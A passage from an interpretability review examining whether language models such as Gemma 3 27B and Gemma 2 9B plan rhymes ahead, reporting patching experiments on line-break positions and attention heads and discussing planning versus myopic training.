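Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In tests that changed one layer at a time, its rhyme depended on the last word up to about layer 30 of 62, and on the line break after that. Size alone can't explain this, since the two larger models in the table show no such effect. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast is large. It measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether Gemma 3 27B adjusted the words leading up to the rhyme.

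In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the position experiment from Claude 3.5 Haiku on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using several transcoders. In the main test, each prompt ended just before the rhyming word. For every model and transcoder, changing features had an effect at only one position, as in Claude. But that position was the last token of the prompt or the one before it, and changes at the line break had no effect. Changing randomly chosen features also had most of its effect at the last token. An effect concentrated at one position may therefore show only where a change has the shortest route to the output.

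He then let the models write the whole last line. A word added at the line break became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. He also replaced all the vectors at the line break, in every layer, with those from a similar poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

Jacopin interprets these results as limiting how widely the Claude finding applies, not as refuting it. His models are small, and he found features by the words they promote, so he may have missed features that represent a plan in another way. But the full replacement doesn't depend on features, so it is good evidence that at the line break these models hold no usable plan for the rhyme. Ma and Rui's results for small models agree with this.

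### How later tokens read the plan

Ma and Rui identified heads in Gemma 3 27B that move the rhyme to the line break. They ranked heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention each gave from the line break to the last word of the first line, which is two tokens back because a comma comes between them. The top three heads had attention weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95.

Replacing the outputs of those three heads with outputs from the other prompt hardly changed the rhyme. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads changed it in 46 percent of samples. A stricter version, which passed on only the information that came from the last word, changed the rhyme in 57 percent. Replacing the entire vector at the best single layer changed it in 63 percent, so the stricter version had 90 percent of that effect. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

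Attention weights were therefore useful for finding candidate heads, but they didn't show how many heads the model needed. The heads that carried the rhyme to the place where Gemma 3 27B used it attended only two tokens back, so someone looking for planning in heads with long attention distances would have skipped them.

Maar and colleagues studied the next step, from the line break to the words of the second line, in Gemma 2 9B. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, seemed to account for most of this step. To test this, the researchers replaced only these heads' outputs with those from a run where the rhyme was changed, then compared the scores of the new and old continuations.

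In one couplet, the first line ended in "reddish brick". Partway through the second line, the original model scored "every trick" 2.6 higher than "sun and rain". Changing the rhyme put "sun and rain" ahead by 5.48, and replacing only the outputs of the two heads put it ahead by 4.61. The two heads therefore accounted for 89 percent of the change, or (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6). Across the four couplets tested, their share ranged from 59 to 93 percent.

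Throughout the second line, these two heads attended only to the last word of the first line and the line break. But the information from those positions significantly affected the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. The heads' attention map therefore didn't show when the model was using the rhyme, and the experimenters had to change the heads' outputs to find out.

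### Planning and myopia

Even clear evidence of planning doesn't tell us whether a model is value-myopic, as we saw with the choice between "a" and "an". Conversely, a model can pre-cache without planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may compute "Austin" at "Texas" and use it two tokens later. They would not call this planning unless the representation of "Austin" also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would fit before any capital. But it would be pre-caching if the model computed "Austin" at "Texas" only because a later prediction would need it.

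The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks more like preparation for later tokens than the article case does. At the line break, the next word was "His", and the "rabbit" features probably helped little in choosing it. They mattered later, for "like" and for the rhyme. Still, a planned ending can influence the first word of a line. In the poem about moonlight, the second line originally began with "Illuminating". It still did when "rabbit" was added, but it began with "Upon" when "green" was added. The representation of the planned rhyme might therefore be partly a breadcrumb.

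For a direct test, researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by training two versions of a model large enough to plan rhymes, one normally and one myopically, and then changing the features at the line break in both. If only the normal model used a planned word there, the plan would depend on the training signal from later tokens. The rhyme studies didn't make this comparison, and training a myopic model that large would be expensive.

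A model may also learn to plan more if it has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token pretraining creates little pressure to plan because the training text supplies the right word even after a wrong prediction. If a model fails to predict "an", the next position still contains "an". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote, so a poor choice can spoil the rest of the output. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on measures of planning than versions with only pretraining. Instruction training often combines several methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.
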